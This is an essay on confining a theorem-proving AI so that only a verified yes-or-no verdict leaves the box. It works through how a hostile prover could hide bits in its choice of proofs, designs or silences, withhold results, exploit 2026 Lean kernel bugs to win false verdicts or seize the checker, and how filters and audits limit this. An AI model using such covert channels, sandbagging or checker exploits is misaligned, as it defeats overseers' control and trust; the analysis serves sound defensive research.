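In Arbital's dialogue about using AI to prevent a catastrophe, Bob speaks for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit. He says MIRI's researchers very rarely have an exact theorem in mind without knowing whether it is provable, and that most of their work is thinking up the theorems. He says Alice's box would advance certain fields of mathematics by decades, but MIRI's own field by perhaps a week or a month. Alice proposes letting the AI suggest theorems as well, and Bob replies that this would give it a rich output channel again.

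In *The NP genie*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson poses a similar puzzle. If an oracle could tell you whether any program would ever halt, which program should you write to get the answer most useful to civilization? Few practical problems come as questions about whether a program halts.

The objection is much weaker for the many mathematical problems that have exact statements. Mathematicians keep long lists of such statements they would like to settle, and OpenAI easily found thousands. Alice's example in the dialogue was the Riemann hypothesis, and *ProofVMM* (2026), a scheme for auditing Lean proofs, cites an independent audit of the formal statement in this year's proof.

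The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 is a good test of what a verdict would preserve and lose. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be assigned values that meet every condition in a list. Each condition has a form such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Trying every assignment can take 2ⁿ steps. As Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, the hypothesis was that the worst-case time is exponential, meaning that for some fixed δ greater than zero, no algorithm can always finish within 2^(δn) steps.

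OpenAI announced a refutation of the hypothesis on October 26. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later and describes an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. If people had instead asked a verdict-only prover whether the hypothesis was false, they would have learned from its one-word answer that algorithms this fast exist for 3-SAT, and that every lower bound resting on the hypothesis had lost its support. They would not have had an algorithm or any idea of why one works. They would also have missed that Anthropic's algorithm counts the solutions, which is a harder problem, because nobody had asked about that.

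Releasing only the verdict would have lost very little of practical use. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger input. Even a bare verdict gives an algorithm of a sort. Leonid Levin showed in 1973 how to run every possible program side by side and test each one's output. On puzzles that have a solution, this takes only a constant factor longer than the fastest program, although the constant is astronomically large.

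Szeider also checked OpenAI's Lean statement. It correctly expresses the intended result, but with a weaker bound that is still below exponential. A verdict on that statement would have been enough to refute the hypothesis.

A verdict-only prover is at a much greater disadvantage with partial results. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of its 372 problems and solutions in special cases for another 27%, or about 100. A checker that had only the original statements would have returned nothing for these 100. To get a "yes", people would have had to guess the right special case in advance.

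The zeta function result shows how hard the guess can be. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the function's nontrivial zeros have real part exactly 1/2, and in October OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues quote the mathematician Frank Calegari, who called this a very strong intermediate result that nobody had imagined anyone would prove without also proving the full hypothesis. Once somebody has stated the result, though, a trustworthy "yes" is as good as a proof for establishing the many other results that had assumed it.

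### Asking again until the whole answer is out

People can recover some of what a verdict leaves out by asking more questions. To find 7/8, they could first ask whether the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 3/4. If they get silence, they ask about 7/8. If they then get a "yes", they ask about 13/16, and so on, halving the remaining range each time. Ten questions narrow the answer to within 0.0005.

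However, the prover has some control over where the search ends. If it could prove the full Riemann hypothesis, it could choose to answer or stay silent at each of the ten questions, and so steer the search to any of 1,024 endpoints. The number that people found useful could therefore also carry a ten-bit message from the prover.

The same procedure works for proofs, programs and engineering designs, as long as people can state formally what counts as a good one. A comment on the Arbital entry points out that the provability oracle is equivalent to a good solver for satisfiability puzzles like 3-SAT. A reply adds that it hardly matters if the solver doesn't reveal its solutions, because one can ask whether any solution starts with 1, then whether any starts with 0, and continue until the whole solution is known.

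For example, suppose that exactly two four-bit designs, 0110 and 1011, meet a specification. People ask whether a valid design begins with 0. An honest prover proves that one does, and further questions lead to 0110. A prover that prefers the other design stays silent, then proves that a valid design begins with 1, and further questions lead to 1011. It has not lied, and the design is valid, but it has chosen which design people receive. With a million valid designs, it could send about twenty bits by choosing among them. A long program might contain 1,000 places where either of two instructions would work, so the prover could send 1,000 bits.

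People can remove this choice by asking for one particular design, such as the shortest one that meets the specification, with ties broken alphabetically. But then they need to know when the answer to a question is really "no", and silence from the system doesn't prove, for example, that no valid design begins with 0.

Sometimes the prover can supply an ordinary formal proof that no such design exists. When every such proof may be far too long to write down, an interactive proof can help. The verifier asks the prover a series of random questions instead of reading a finished text. In a standard example, the prover tries to show that two networks of points and lines differ by more than the labels on their points. In each round, the verifier secretly picks one network, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. If the networks are different, a powerful enough prover can always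 tell. If they are the same, it can only guess, and its chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

Interactive proofs with an efficient verifier can settle exactly those questions that a computer can answer using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size, however long the computation takes. This result, known as IP = PSPACE, dates from 1990. One such question is whether any design of a given length meets a specification that a computer can check efficiently. An interactive-proof oracle keeps the whole exchange inside the box and releases only the verifier's conclusion.

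If the prover must prove every "no" as well as every "yes", it can't choose among valid designs and can only choose when to stop cooperating. If it takes a million questions to extract a million-bit design, the prover has about a million places to stop, so it can send about twenty bits. Without these proofs, the leak can grow by a full bit with every question, as fast as the extracted design. Requiring the proofs may be hard in practice, however, because the prover's side of an interactive proof can take an enormous amount of computing.

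The extracted design can also be dangerous without containing a hidden message. If the specification omits something important, the shortest design that satisfies it may be harmful even when the prover works correctly.

### Short answers without proofs

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) try to limit an oracle's answers without requiring formal proof. Their "low-bandwidth oracle" chooses from a list of answers that people believe are harmless. They pessimistically assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that its main goal is to escape, and that at least one possible message would get it released. The designers might estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. In the most extreme version, the oracle answers a single question with "yes" or "no".

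Such an oracle's safety also depends on its goal. Armstrong and O'Rourke require that its reward depend only on the current question, because otherwise it might give a series of answers that are harmless individually but dangerous in combination. Two oracles could also produce such a combination. Suppose people are confident that any five-bit message is safe, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. If they can't judge either half until they have both, each oracle can deliver half of a dangerous ten-bit message. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that divide into small parts, so that people can verify each answer before asking for the next.

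A proof checker does this for every "yes". It also avoids a problem with their own examples. If an oracle predicts that a stock will do well, investors may buy it and help make the prediction come true. Whether a theorem is provable doesn't depend on what anyone says about it.

### When the prover stays silent

When a prover returns no proof, a checker can't tell whether it failed to find one or withheld it. A prover can therefore send a message to an accomplice through its choice of which proofs to withhold. The same choice can influence people who aren't looking for a message, because they choose their next questions based on the answers they already have. By withholding certain results, a prover could make one line of research look hopeless and another promising.

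OpenAI's release left more than 3,600 problems unanswered. Leech and colleagues point out that its success rate of about 9% was well below the 45% in an earlier announcement by the company. Nothing suggests that the model was holding back, and the new problems may have been harder. But outsiders have little evidence to judge by. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the company published ten summaries of the model's reasoning, all for problems on which it reported results.

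The company itself can search its records for signs that a model gave up too easily, but the operators of a verdict-only prover have destroyed the records they would need to do this. Tighter confinement therefore restricts the prover's output but also makes it harder to tell whether the prover is using its full ability.

Operators have some defenses that don't require opening the box. They can commit to a list of questions before seeing any answers, so that no silence affects what they ask next. This means giving up the step-by-step searches that make verdicts more useful. They can also mix in statements that other systems have already proved, and discard any prover that fails on too many of them. If a prover faces 290 such statements and will be discarded after a sixth failure, it can choose among only about 17 billion patterns of answers and silences without being discarded. Those patterns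 can carry about 34 bits, compared with 290 if there were no limit on failures. This second defense works only if the other systems are honest, since several provers could all withhold the same results.

Another approach is to remove the prover's reason for staying silent. Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the counterfactual oracle, earns a reward only on the rare occasions when an automatic system scores its answer and nobody will see it. Otherwise its reward is zero whatever it says, so it gains nothing by influencing its readers. This could suit a prover well, because the checker can score its answers immediately. But it would work only if the AI cared about nothing except its reward, and confinement was attractive because people didn't need to know what the AI wanted.

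### Answers that no checker can verify

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) are more pessimistic about machine-checkable proofs in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, which considers them in a different setting. They treat a language model as a predictor of text. If people ask it for a document far beyond human ability, such as a complete solution to the problem of aligning AI, the model may predict what a hostile superintelligence would write, because that could be the most likely author. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that requiring the output to be a machine-readable proof would make every valid output harmless, because people know how to formally verify almost none of the things they might want from a powerful AI. They also expect any verification system to have vulnerabilities, especially if a human ever sees the output.

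The danger to human readers is a good reason not to release proofs, but a box that destroys its proofs avoids that danger. Vulnerabilities in the checker would matter whether or not the proofs were released. The objection that few outputs can be verified is a more general form of Bob's, and Alice's box doesn't overcome it. Engineers can write formal specifications for some software and hardware, so verdicts could be useful somewhat beyond pure mathematics. But nobody knows how to write a formal statement that is provable exactly when a medical treatment is safe or a policy is wise.

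## Whether the proof checker can be trusted as the gate

The case for a verdict-only prover assumed that the checker accepts only valid proofs and that the prover can't take control of it. The first assumption can fail while the second holds. A checker that accepts a false theorem still sends out only one word at the preset time. But if the prover takes control of the checker, the prover can send anything the machine allows.

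### False verdicts and captured checkers

Suppose the prover can exploit a bug in the proof checker to prove False, the statement that is never true. Every other statement follows from False, so the prover can get a "yes" for any statement. If the box accepts only proofs of the original statement, the answer is still "yes" or silence and carries at most one bit, but a "yes" no longer shows that the statement is true.

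If the checker is broken, a box that accepts a proof of either the statement or its negation can leak about 1.6 bits per question instead of one, because the prover can choose among "proved", "disproved" and no answer. A broken checker also removes the limit set by the prover's ability. On OpenAI's 4,000 or so problems, a model able to settle only 372 could send at most 372 bits through a sound checker. If it could "prove" anything, it could send about 6,300.

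That is still less than a kilobyte, and the operators can calculate it in advance. They can't do this for a captured checker, meaning one that runs instructions the prover chose. A captured checker could change the wording or timing of the answer, or use any disk or network connection it can access.

Designers can protect the bound on leaked information by enforcing it outside the checker. For example, the checker's only link to the outside could be a simple device that reads one signal at a preset time and treats anything other than a clear "yes", including a crash or a delay, as silence. The device never reads the proof, so the prover can't use a strange proof to attack it. If the device works and nothing else leaves the machine, a prover that takes control of the checker can only make it give a false verdict.

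### What a Lean check relies on

Hales (2026) writes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof generally has too many steps to check by hand, so anyone who trusts it is also trusting a computer.

The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software whose failure would break a security guarantee. For a Lean check, it includes much more than the kernel. The official kernel depends on Lean's runtime, which manages its memory, and on a library that does arithmetic with very large numbers. It also depends on the compiler that translated its source code into machine instructions, the operating system that isolates it from other programs, and a processor and memory that work as their manufacturers describe.

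The documentation for Comparator, the verification program behind the Lean leaderboard, lists many of the assumptions behind trusting a proof checker. The user writes a "challenge" file that contains the statement, and the prover supplies a "solution" file. Comparator checks that the solution proves the same statement, uses only permitted axioms and is accepted by Lean's kernel. The result is reliable only if everything the challenge imports is trustworthy, the kernel is correct and the solution can't escape from its sandbox, which depends on the operating system and the hardware. The user must also not have compiled the solution before running Comparator, because its code could have altered the challenge.

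### Building a project runs the prover's code

That last condition follows from how Lean works. Lean runs some of a project's code while building it, and that code can change how Lean reads the rest of the project. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives examples. A project can redefine the syntax for theorems so that the source doesn't mean what it appears to mean. It can also run code as soon as another file imports it, and that code could overwrite the user's copy of Lean.

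In their current guide, Lean's developers put unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately malicious ones and recommend comparator for them. In an earlier version, they warned that building a determined attacker's library without protection could compromise the computer, "after which no further meaningful checks are possible".

Checking an exported proof is much safer. An exporter writes the definitions, statements and proof terms to a text file in a fixed format, and the checker reads this file as data instead of running it. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, exports it there, and gives the exported proof to the kernel.

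Under the transitivity rule, the build step must be confined along with the prover, because it runs the prover's code. Comparator's sandbox protects the verdict by restricting what the solution can write, but it isn't designed for confinement and lets the solution read the whole file system. A box designer should therefore put the build and the exporter in the box with the prover and pass only the exported file to the checker. The prover could forge this file, but the checker would still examine every proof in it.

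The proof checker needs its own confinement, even if it never builds anything, because a text file can attack the program that reads it. Comparator runs the kernel in its own process. According to its documentation, this should be safe because the worst that can happen at that stage is a wrong acceptance. But three weeks after the July bugs, a patch release from Lean (2026) fixed a fault that let a specially made input corrupt the official kernel's memory on machines with at least 18 gigabytes free. The release notes mention only a proof of False as the result, but attackers often use memory corruption to run their own code.

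### The soundness bugs of 2026

People found very few serious bugs in Lean's kernel for many years. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike of them this year, in Lean's checkers and in other proof assistants, as AI models became very good at finding bugs.

Lean released two urgent kernel fixes in July. Patrick Hulin found the first bug with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug could make the kernel accept any theorem, but only if the attacker's code ran in the kernel's process. According to Lean (2026), comparator was not affected.

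The other bug did get past comparator. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance and without `sorry`. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1.

The disproof was invalid. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel had failed to check part of a certain kind of type definition. Lean's ordinary front end would have caught the mistake, but a project can send definitions straight to the kernel. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of False and reported it on July 28, and Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later. Lean's notice that day confirmed that the bug worked even against comparator (Lean, 2026).

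Most of the later reports came from Daniel Selsam at OpenAI, who used the company's AI models to look for more bugs. The August 10 release notes from Lean (2026) list two soundness bugs, including the one behind the Collatz disproof, that could get past comparator unless the user also ran an external checker. In September, Lean (2026) described three more ways to prove False, including the memory fault.

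The security company Trail of Bits found a different kind of failure while using GPT-5.6 to test a code-review tool. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a text-handling function whose compiled code disagreed with its logical definition on an extreme input. This mismatch led to a contradiction, which made possible a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel wasn't at fault, because the proof used `native_decide`, which adds the compiler to the trusted computing base. Listing the proof's axioms reveals this reliance on the compiler, and comparator rejects such a proof unless the user has permitted the extra axiom.

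| What failed | How it failed | How other checkers fared |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel (July) | It skipped a check on some type definitions | The newest nanoda rejected the exploit, but a week-old version accepted it; lean4lean had the same bug |
| Kernel (August) | Earlier comparisons could change the results of later ones | nanoda rejected the false proofs |
| Kernel (August) | It misjudged whether some terms were propositions | nanoda accepted the false proof; lean4lean probably lacks the bug |
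| Runtime (August) | A crafted input could corrupt memory | Kernels that don't use Lean's runtime were unaffected |
| Arithmetic library (August) | Old versions made mistakes in rare cases | Kernels that don't use the library can catch these |
| Compiler (August) | Compiled code disagreed with a logical definition | External checkers can't check proofs that rely on compiled code |

Nanoda, the main independent checker for Lean, is written in Rust. Lean4lean is another checker, and Mario Carneiro and others are working on a proof that it is correct.

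All of these were implementation errors rather than contradictions in Lean's logic, and Lean's developers fixed them quickly. But a verdict released before somebody notices a bug may still be wrong.

### How much independence the July case leaves

Adding a second checker protects better against accidental errors than against a prover that is looking for bugs. If two checkers each had an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of accepting a particular false proof by accident, both would accept it only once in 10,000 times. The July disproof, however, exploited separate bugs in the official kernel and the older nanoda. It placed an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted at a point that the official kernel failed to check. An attacker who can combine bugs like this needs to find one in each checker, so a second checker may do no more than double the attacker's work.

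A user with the current version of nanoda, the second checker, would still have rejected the disproof. Jeremy Chen had independently reported the nanoda bug, and its developers had fixed it a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Operators of a box should therefore use checkers with fixes for every publicly reported bug, since the prover may have learned about these bugs in training.

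Checkers can also share mistakes. Lean4lean had the July bug because its developers had ported that part from the official kernel. The August bug about propositions is stronger evidence that checkers don't fail independently, because the official kernel and nanoda accepted the same false proof even though different people had written the two checkers.

By late November, the Lean Kernel Arena, a public testing site run by Lean, listed 36 checkers in languages from Rust to COBOL. The official kernel and nanoda rejected all 97 invalid proofs in the tests, while nine of the other checkers accepted at least one. The tests include exploits that developers have already fixed, so a perfect score mostly shows resistance to known attacks. Some of the checkers are versions or translations of others, so the 36 are not all independent.

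Running several checkers can increase the leak if the operators publish each result. A prover that could exploit a different bug in each of five checkers could control each result separately and send up to five bits. To keep the limit at one bit, the box should output "yes" only if every checker accepts, and otherwise output nothing.

### Checkers that come with their own proofs

A better solution is to prove that the checker is correct. De Moura (2026) announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean now includes con-leche, the first Lean kernel written in Lean with a proof of consistency. Anthropic's Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so if set theory is consistent, con-leche's algorithm can't accept a proof of False.

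This rules out the kind of programming mistake behind the Collatz disproof, and con-leche is fast enough for practical use, checking all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds with eight threads. But its proof doesn't cover bugs in Lean's compiler or runtime, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. The result, con-ron, depends on a different compiler and runtime, which are unlikely to have the same bugs. With a single command, users can now run the official kernel, four others, and a version of the official kernel designed to stop when its memory becomes corrupted.

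In November, mathematicians used con-leche, which Claude wrote, to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Claude had helped to write. The official kernel has checked con-leche's own proof, and anyone with doubts can check it again with kernels that people wrote, so this is less circular than it sounds. They would still have to read the formal statement of what con-leche guarantees. A proof of consistency covers only what the checker accepts, and doesn't show that a prover can't take control of the computer it runs on.

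Exporting and rechecking everything doesn't scale to the largest projects. De Moura mentions one of more than 50 million lines, and proposals for libraries of over a billion. At this size, operators may be tempted to skip the independent checks on the proofs that are hardest to inspect by hand.

### What a verdict-only box loses when a checker fails

The LessWrong post records a $256 bet between Max, a formal-methods researcher, and Thomas, a Lean programmer. Max bets that within a year someone will publish an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator but has a flaw that experienced Lean programmers take at least 48 hours to find. The flaw could be a subtly wrong statement or a bug in Lean.

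Max argues that reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat, and that Lean is an obvious place to train them. He thinks it is unclear whether OpenAI's models found all their soundness bugs because someone asked them to, or found some while cheating in training. Breitner wrote that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to. This is somewhat reassuring about current behavior, but confinement has to work even if the prover does try to exploit bugs.

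Thomas also expects more bugs and more cheating. He bets against Max because people can examine the exported proof from many angles without running any of the prover's code. For instance, if someone writes the malformed definition in the Collatz disproof as ordinary Lean source, Lean immediately reports an error. According to the post, everyone who reviewed the disproof, including Claude, could tell it was cheating.

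A verdict-only box removes this protection. If operators had run one in mid-July with comparator and the version of nanoda available then, a prover that exploited both bugs could have obtained the verdict "disproved" for the Collatz conjecture. The operators would then have destroyed the only evidence that the verdict was wrong.

They could seal the exported proof instead of destroying it, and run it through newer checkers later. Each new result they published could carry up to one more bit, and the sealed file would need protection for as long as it existed. They could also run automatic versions of Thomas's inspections inside the box and release a "yes" only if the proof passed them all. These inspections would catch the tricks their designers had thought of, but might miss new ones.

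### Whether the formal statement is the intended one

A perfect checker can still give a misleading verdict if people misunderstand the statement it checked. The first test in Kevin Buzzard's Xena Project post on AI-written Lean code is whether the Lean statement matches the theorem in the paper. The Lean code for about 38 of OpenAI's October results fails this test because it doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For many of OpenAI's papers, people had not yet run all of Buzzard's tests.

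Formal checking is still quite useful. OpenAI retracted three of its 722 papers because of a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code.

The classification of finite simple groups is a difficult case because its formal statement depends on AI-written definitions. Buzzard thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is good evidence if any errors in the definitions are accidental, since an accidental error would probably make the theorem false. It is much weaker evidence if the prover wrote the definitions itself, since it could have chosen ones that made the proof easier. Comparator's documentation rules out such definitions by requiring everything the challenge imports to be trustworthy.

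Questions that leave part of the answer blank are also risky. Comparator lets a user ask whether the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to some unspecified statement, in the hope that the prover will fill in "true" or "false". But the prover can fill in the Riemann hypothesis itself and correctly prove the trivial equivalence. Comparator's documentation therefore requires a separate check of every filled-in answer. For a box that accepts either a proof or a disproof, it is safer to write out the statement and its negation beforehand.

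The proof checker doesn't test whether a Lean proof matches a paper's written argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion does not correspond to the written proof. They also proved that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, so people can't rely on software alone to translate it faithfully. A verdict-only prover avoids part of this problem because it releases no written argument, so its operators need a faithful translation only of the statement.

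Buzzard's next test is whether the code compiles. When Anthropic asked him to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He told Anthropic he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he saw it compile, and the company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Nothing suggests a problem with that machine, but it was part of the trusted computing base for his check. If the aim is to guard against the prover, the prover's developer should not also supply the computer used to check the proof.

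## How much a released proof can carry

Most people who run a prover want the proof itself, to learn from, build on or recheck later. A proof that leaves the box is a legitimate channel in Lampson's sense, like the bill in his example, but it can carry far more hidden information. Lampson's service could encode information in its choice of the last two digits of a price, while a prover makes many thousands of such choices in a long proof.

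### Many proofs of one theorem

The small theorem `swap_sides` states that if m equals n, then n equals m, and calls the assumption h. Lean accepts any one of these lines as its proof:

```
exact h.symm
exact Eq.symm h
rw [h]
omega
```

The two lines that begin with `exact` are different ways of writing the same proof. `rw [h]` replaces m with n in the goal, which leaves n = n, and `omega` calls a general procedure for whole-number arithmetic. Someone who sees which of the four lines arrived can learn two bits from the choice, in addition to learning that the theorem is true.

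If a prover could have sent any of N acceptable proofs, its choice among them can carry up to log₂ N bits. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) derives this bound from information theory and uses it to limit what a manipulated AI agent can leak. A channel's capacity is the largest possible value of H(Y) − H(Y|X). Here H(Y) is the receiver's average uncertainty about the output before it arrives, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that would remain if the receiver knew what the sender had chosen. A file arrives exactly as the prover sent it, so H(Y|X) is zero. The largest possible value of H(Y) is log₂ N, which occurs when all N outputs are equally likely.

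N counts only the proofs that the prover can find and that the operators' rules allow. The operators can't tell how many proofs the prover can find, so a cautious operator has to count every proof the rules allow. Without a limit on length, that number is infinite, because a prover can always add a true lemma that the proof doesn't need.

Even a kernel proved correct would accept every valid proof, so the checker doesn't reduce N below the number of valid proofs.

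### Thirteen million lines

The largest Lean proof that Anthropic had released by August was its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the proof has about 13 million lines, or 10.5 million without software-generated boilerplate. It contains 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 smaller supporting lemmas.

If the average line takes up 50 bytes, including the line break, the whole proof is 650 megabytes long, which is the raw upper limit on the information it can carry. The limit would be 390 megabytes at 30 bytes a line and just over a gigabyte at 80.

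The usable capacity is lower, because almost no text of that length is a valid proof. Changing one character at random will usually stop a line from compiling. The rules of the language and the names of existing theorems determine much of the text, and 2.5 million lines, or 125 megabytes at the same line length, are generated boilerplate.

Even if the prover had only two ways to prove each of the 533,000 lemmas, and could choose between them independently for each lemma, it could have produced 2^533,000 different files. That is enough for a message of about 67 kilobytes, or some 11,000 English words. With 1,024 ways to prove each lemma, the message could be ten times as long.

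Allowing comments would raise the figure back towards the raw limit. Lean ignores comments, so a prover could surround a short proof with hundreds of megabytes of arbitrary text.

Nothing suggests that Claude hid anything in the Fermat proof, but the theorem did not determine the proof's text. Anthropic reports that about 7% of the lines outside the boilerplate came from early attempts that failed. That is roughly 735,000 lines, and a run with a different history would have produced different ones. Someone looking for a hidden message would have to distinguish deliberate choices from a huge number of accidental ones.

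### Cleaning a proof before release

Operators can put a fixed program between the box and the reader to turn many different proofs into the same output. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* gives the general rule for such filters. If a filter can emit only D permitted messages or a rejection, the sender can convey at most log₂(D + 1) bits per output. This limit follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem in information theory that processing a message cannot add information about its source.

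The strictest filter discards the proof and releases only the verdict, so D is 1 and the limit is one bit, but the whole argument is lost. For people who want a value rather than an argument, the filter can also release the value under the same one-bit limit, provided the prover first proves inside the box that this value is the only correct one. Since no other value would pass, the prover can only give the right one or none.

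A much milder filter deletes comments, standardizes the layout and replaces the name of each new lemma with a number. Lean's exporter already does some of this because it writes out proof terms rather than source code. For example, `exact h.symm` and `exact Eq.symm h` produce the same term. The filter can also use a fixed rule to order lemmas that don't depend on one another, and readers lose little from this. Ten such lemmas can appear in 3,628,800 orders, so their order can carry almost 22 bits.

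Readers lose a lot when names are removed, because a library whose theorems run from `lemma_1` to `lemma_533000` is hard to search and harder to learn from. Stripping also leaves the prover free to choose its lemmas and overall argument, so it removes the easiest places to write a message but doesn't set a low limit on the message's length.

A more thorough filter reduces the proof to a normal form by applying fixed rewriting rules until none applies. The rules remove detours. For example, if a proof first proves a fact for every number and then uses it only for the number 5, the rules turn it into a direct proof for 5. In Lean, a general lemma like this is a function that takes a number and returns a proof, so the rules remove the detour by running the function on 5. Two proofs that differ only in their detours then have the same normal form.

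However, normal forms can be far too long to write down. If every lemma in a chain uses the one before it twice, writing the lemmas out in full doubles the length at each step, and after 30 steps the proof contains more than a billion copies of the first lemma. The Fermat proof has hundreds of thousands of lemmas in many layers, so its normal form would probably not fit on any computer. Mathematicians would also lose the division into lemmas, which is often the most useful part of a proof. And N would still be greater than one, because normalization doesn't turn one argument into another. For example, Euclid's and Euler's proofs that there are infinitely many primes would still be different after normalization.

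Operators could instead prefer short proofs. Under a limit of 1,000 bytes, fixed in advance, a proof can carry at most about 8,000 bits, but some theorems have no proof that short. Accepting only the shortest proof would remove the prover's choice completely, as it does for engineering designs, but somebody would have to show that no shorter proof exists. There are 2^120 possible texts of just 20 characters from a 64-symbol alphabet to rule out, and interesting proofs are much longer. If the operators settle for the shortest proof the prover says it found, the prover can still choose which short proof to submit. Very short Lean proofs also tend to be hard to read.

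The most promising filter, at least for theorems of moderate difficulty, has trusted software write the proof that people see. The prover sends only a few hints, such as the names of library theorems to use. An ordinary, predictable program then uses these hints to search for a proof and releases its own text. The proof assistant Isabelle has long had a similar tool called Sledgehammer, though its purpose is to make proofs reliable, not to confine a prover. Sledgehammer sends a problem to powerful outside programs, keeps the list of facts they used, and has a simpler procedure inside Isabelle prove the theorem again from that list.

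The hints then limit how much information the prover can send through the released proof, however long that proof is. Picking one theorem from a library of 262,144 takes 18 bits, so a list of five carries at most 90. Five such hints for each of the 533,000 lemmas in the Fermat proof would come to about six megabytes, less than a hundredth of the raw size of the file. But the trusted program would also need the statements of the lemmas, and the prover wrote those and many of the definitions they depend on. The method works best when the trusted program can prove large steps without help, because a weak program needs hints so detailed that they amount to a proof.

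### Equal proofs in unequal files

Lean's own logic might seem to make all this unnecessary, because it treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal:

```
example (P : Prop) (a b : P) : a = b := rfl
```

This line means that any two proofs a and b of the statement P are equal. Lean accepts it with `rfl`, the proof that a thing equals itself. Logicians call this property proof irrelevance. It is useful because Lean often pairs a proof with an ordinary object. For instance, a positive number can be a pair of a number and a proof that it is greater than zero. Without proof irrelevance, the number 5 with one proof attached might not equal the number 5 with another.

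Two proofs of the same theorem are equal in Lean, but the files that contain them can differ. Similarly, anyone who reads a note can see whether it says 2 + 2 or 4, though both stand for the same number. A file containing `rw [h]` and a file containing `omega` have different bytes and different checking times, and Lean's `#print` command displays the different proof terms they produce.

Proof irrelevance lets the operators replace a prover's proof with any other proof of the same statement, and the later theorems that relied on it will still hold. This is why trusted software can safely rewrite the proofs in a large project one at a time. The operators could also publish a library of checked statements without any of the proofs, and other mathematicians could still build on it. They would have to trust the operators' check, and the prover's choice of lemmas would still be visible. Definitions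 would need separate care, because proof irrelevance doesn't apply to them.

### Information that a rerun can't explain

Researchers who work on verifying AI agreements have tried to limit how much of an output anyone could have chosen, without changing the output as filters do. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, considers a data center whose owner has promised to run only certain kinds of AI work. An inspector wants to be sure that the center's ordinary outputs don't conceal the results of other work.

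In the proposed architecture, the owner's computers connect to the outside only through an interlock, a device that the inspector controls. The interlock records commitments (short codes that fix the data without revealing it) to the encrypted traffic. From time to time, the inspector picks an output at random and challenges the owner to show that permitted work on the recorded inputs would have predicted it.

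Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the permitted computation assigns probability p to a token, the token contains log₂(1/p) bits that the computation doesn't explain. A token predicted with certainty contains none, one with probability 1/2 contains one bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 contains ten. Better prediction therefore leaves less room for a message.

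The two sides don't trust each other's hardware, so the paper offers three ways to do the recomputation. The owner can do it inside an enclosure the inspector controls, the inspector can do it inside one the owner controls, or the owner can supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was correct without revealing its private data. The paper only outlines a prototype, so measurements have to come from related work.

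*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who controls the server that runs a language model and wants to smuggle out the model's weights, the numbers that define it, inside its replies. A separate, trusted server reruns a random sample of the replies with the same model and random seed.

The rerun may not give exactly the same tokens, because computers round numbers as they add them. The result therefore depends slightly on the order of addition, which can change with the number of requests a chip is handling. The trusted server has to accept any token that rounding alone could plausibly have produced, and the attacker can choose among those. Rinberg and colleagues prove that the attacker's chance of getting a random n-bit message past the check is better than blind guessing by at most (N − 1)/2ⁿ, where N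 is the number of replies the check would accept. To succeed reliably, the attacker needs N to be close to 2ⁿ, so the earlier limit of log₂ N bits still applies.

On a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, their check reduced the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5%. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. For a 650-megabyte proof, 0.5% would be about 3.3 megabytes, roughly the length of *War and Peace*.

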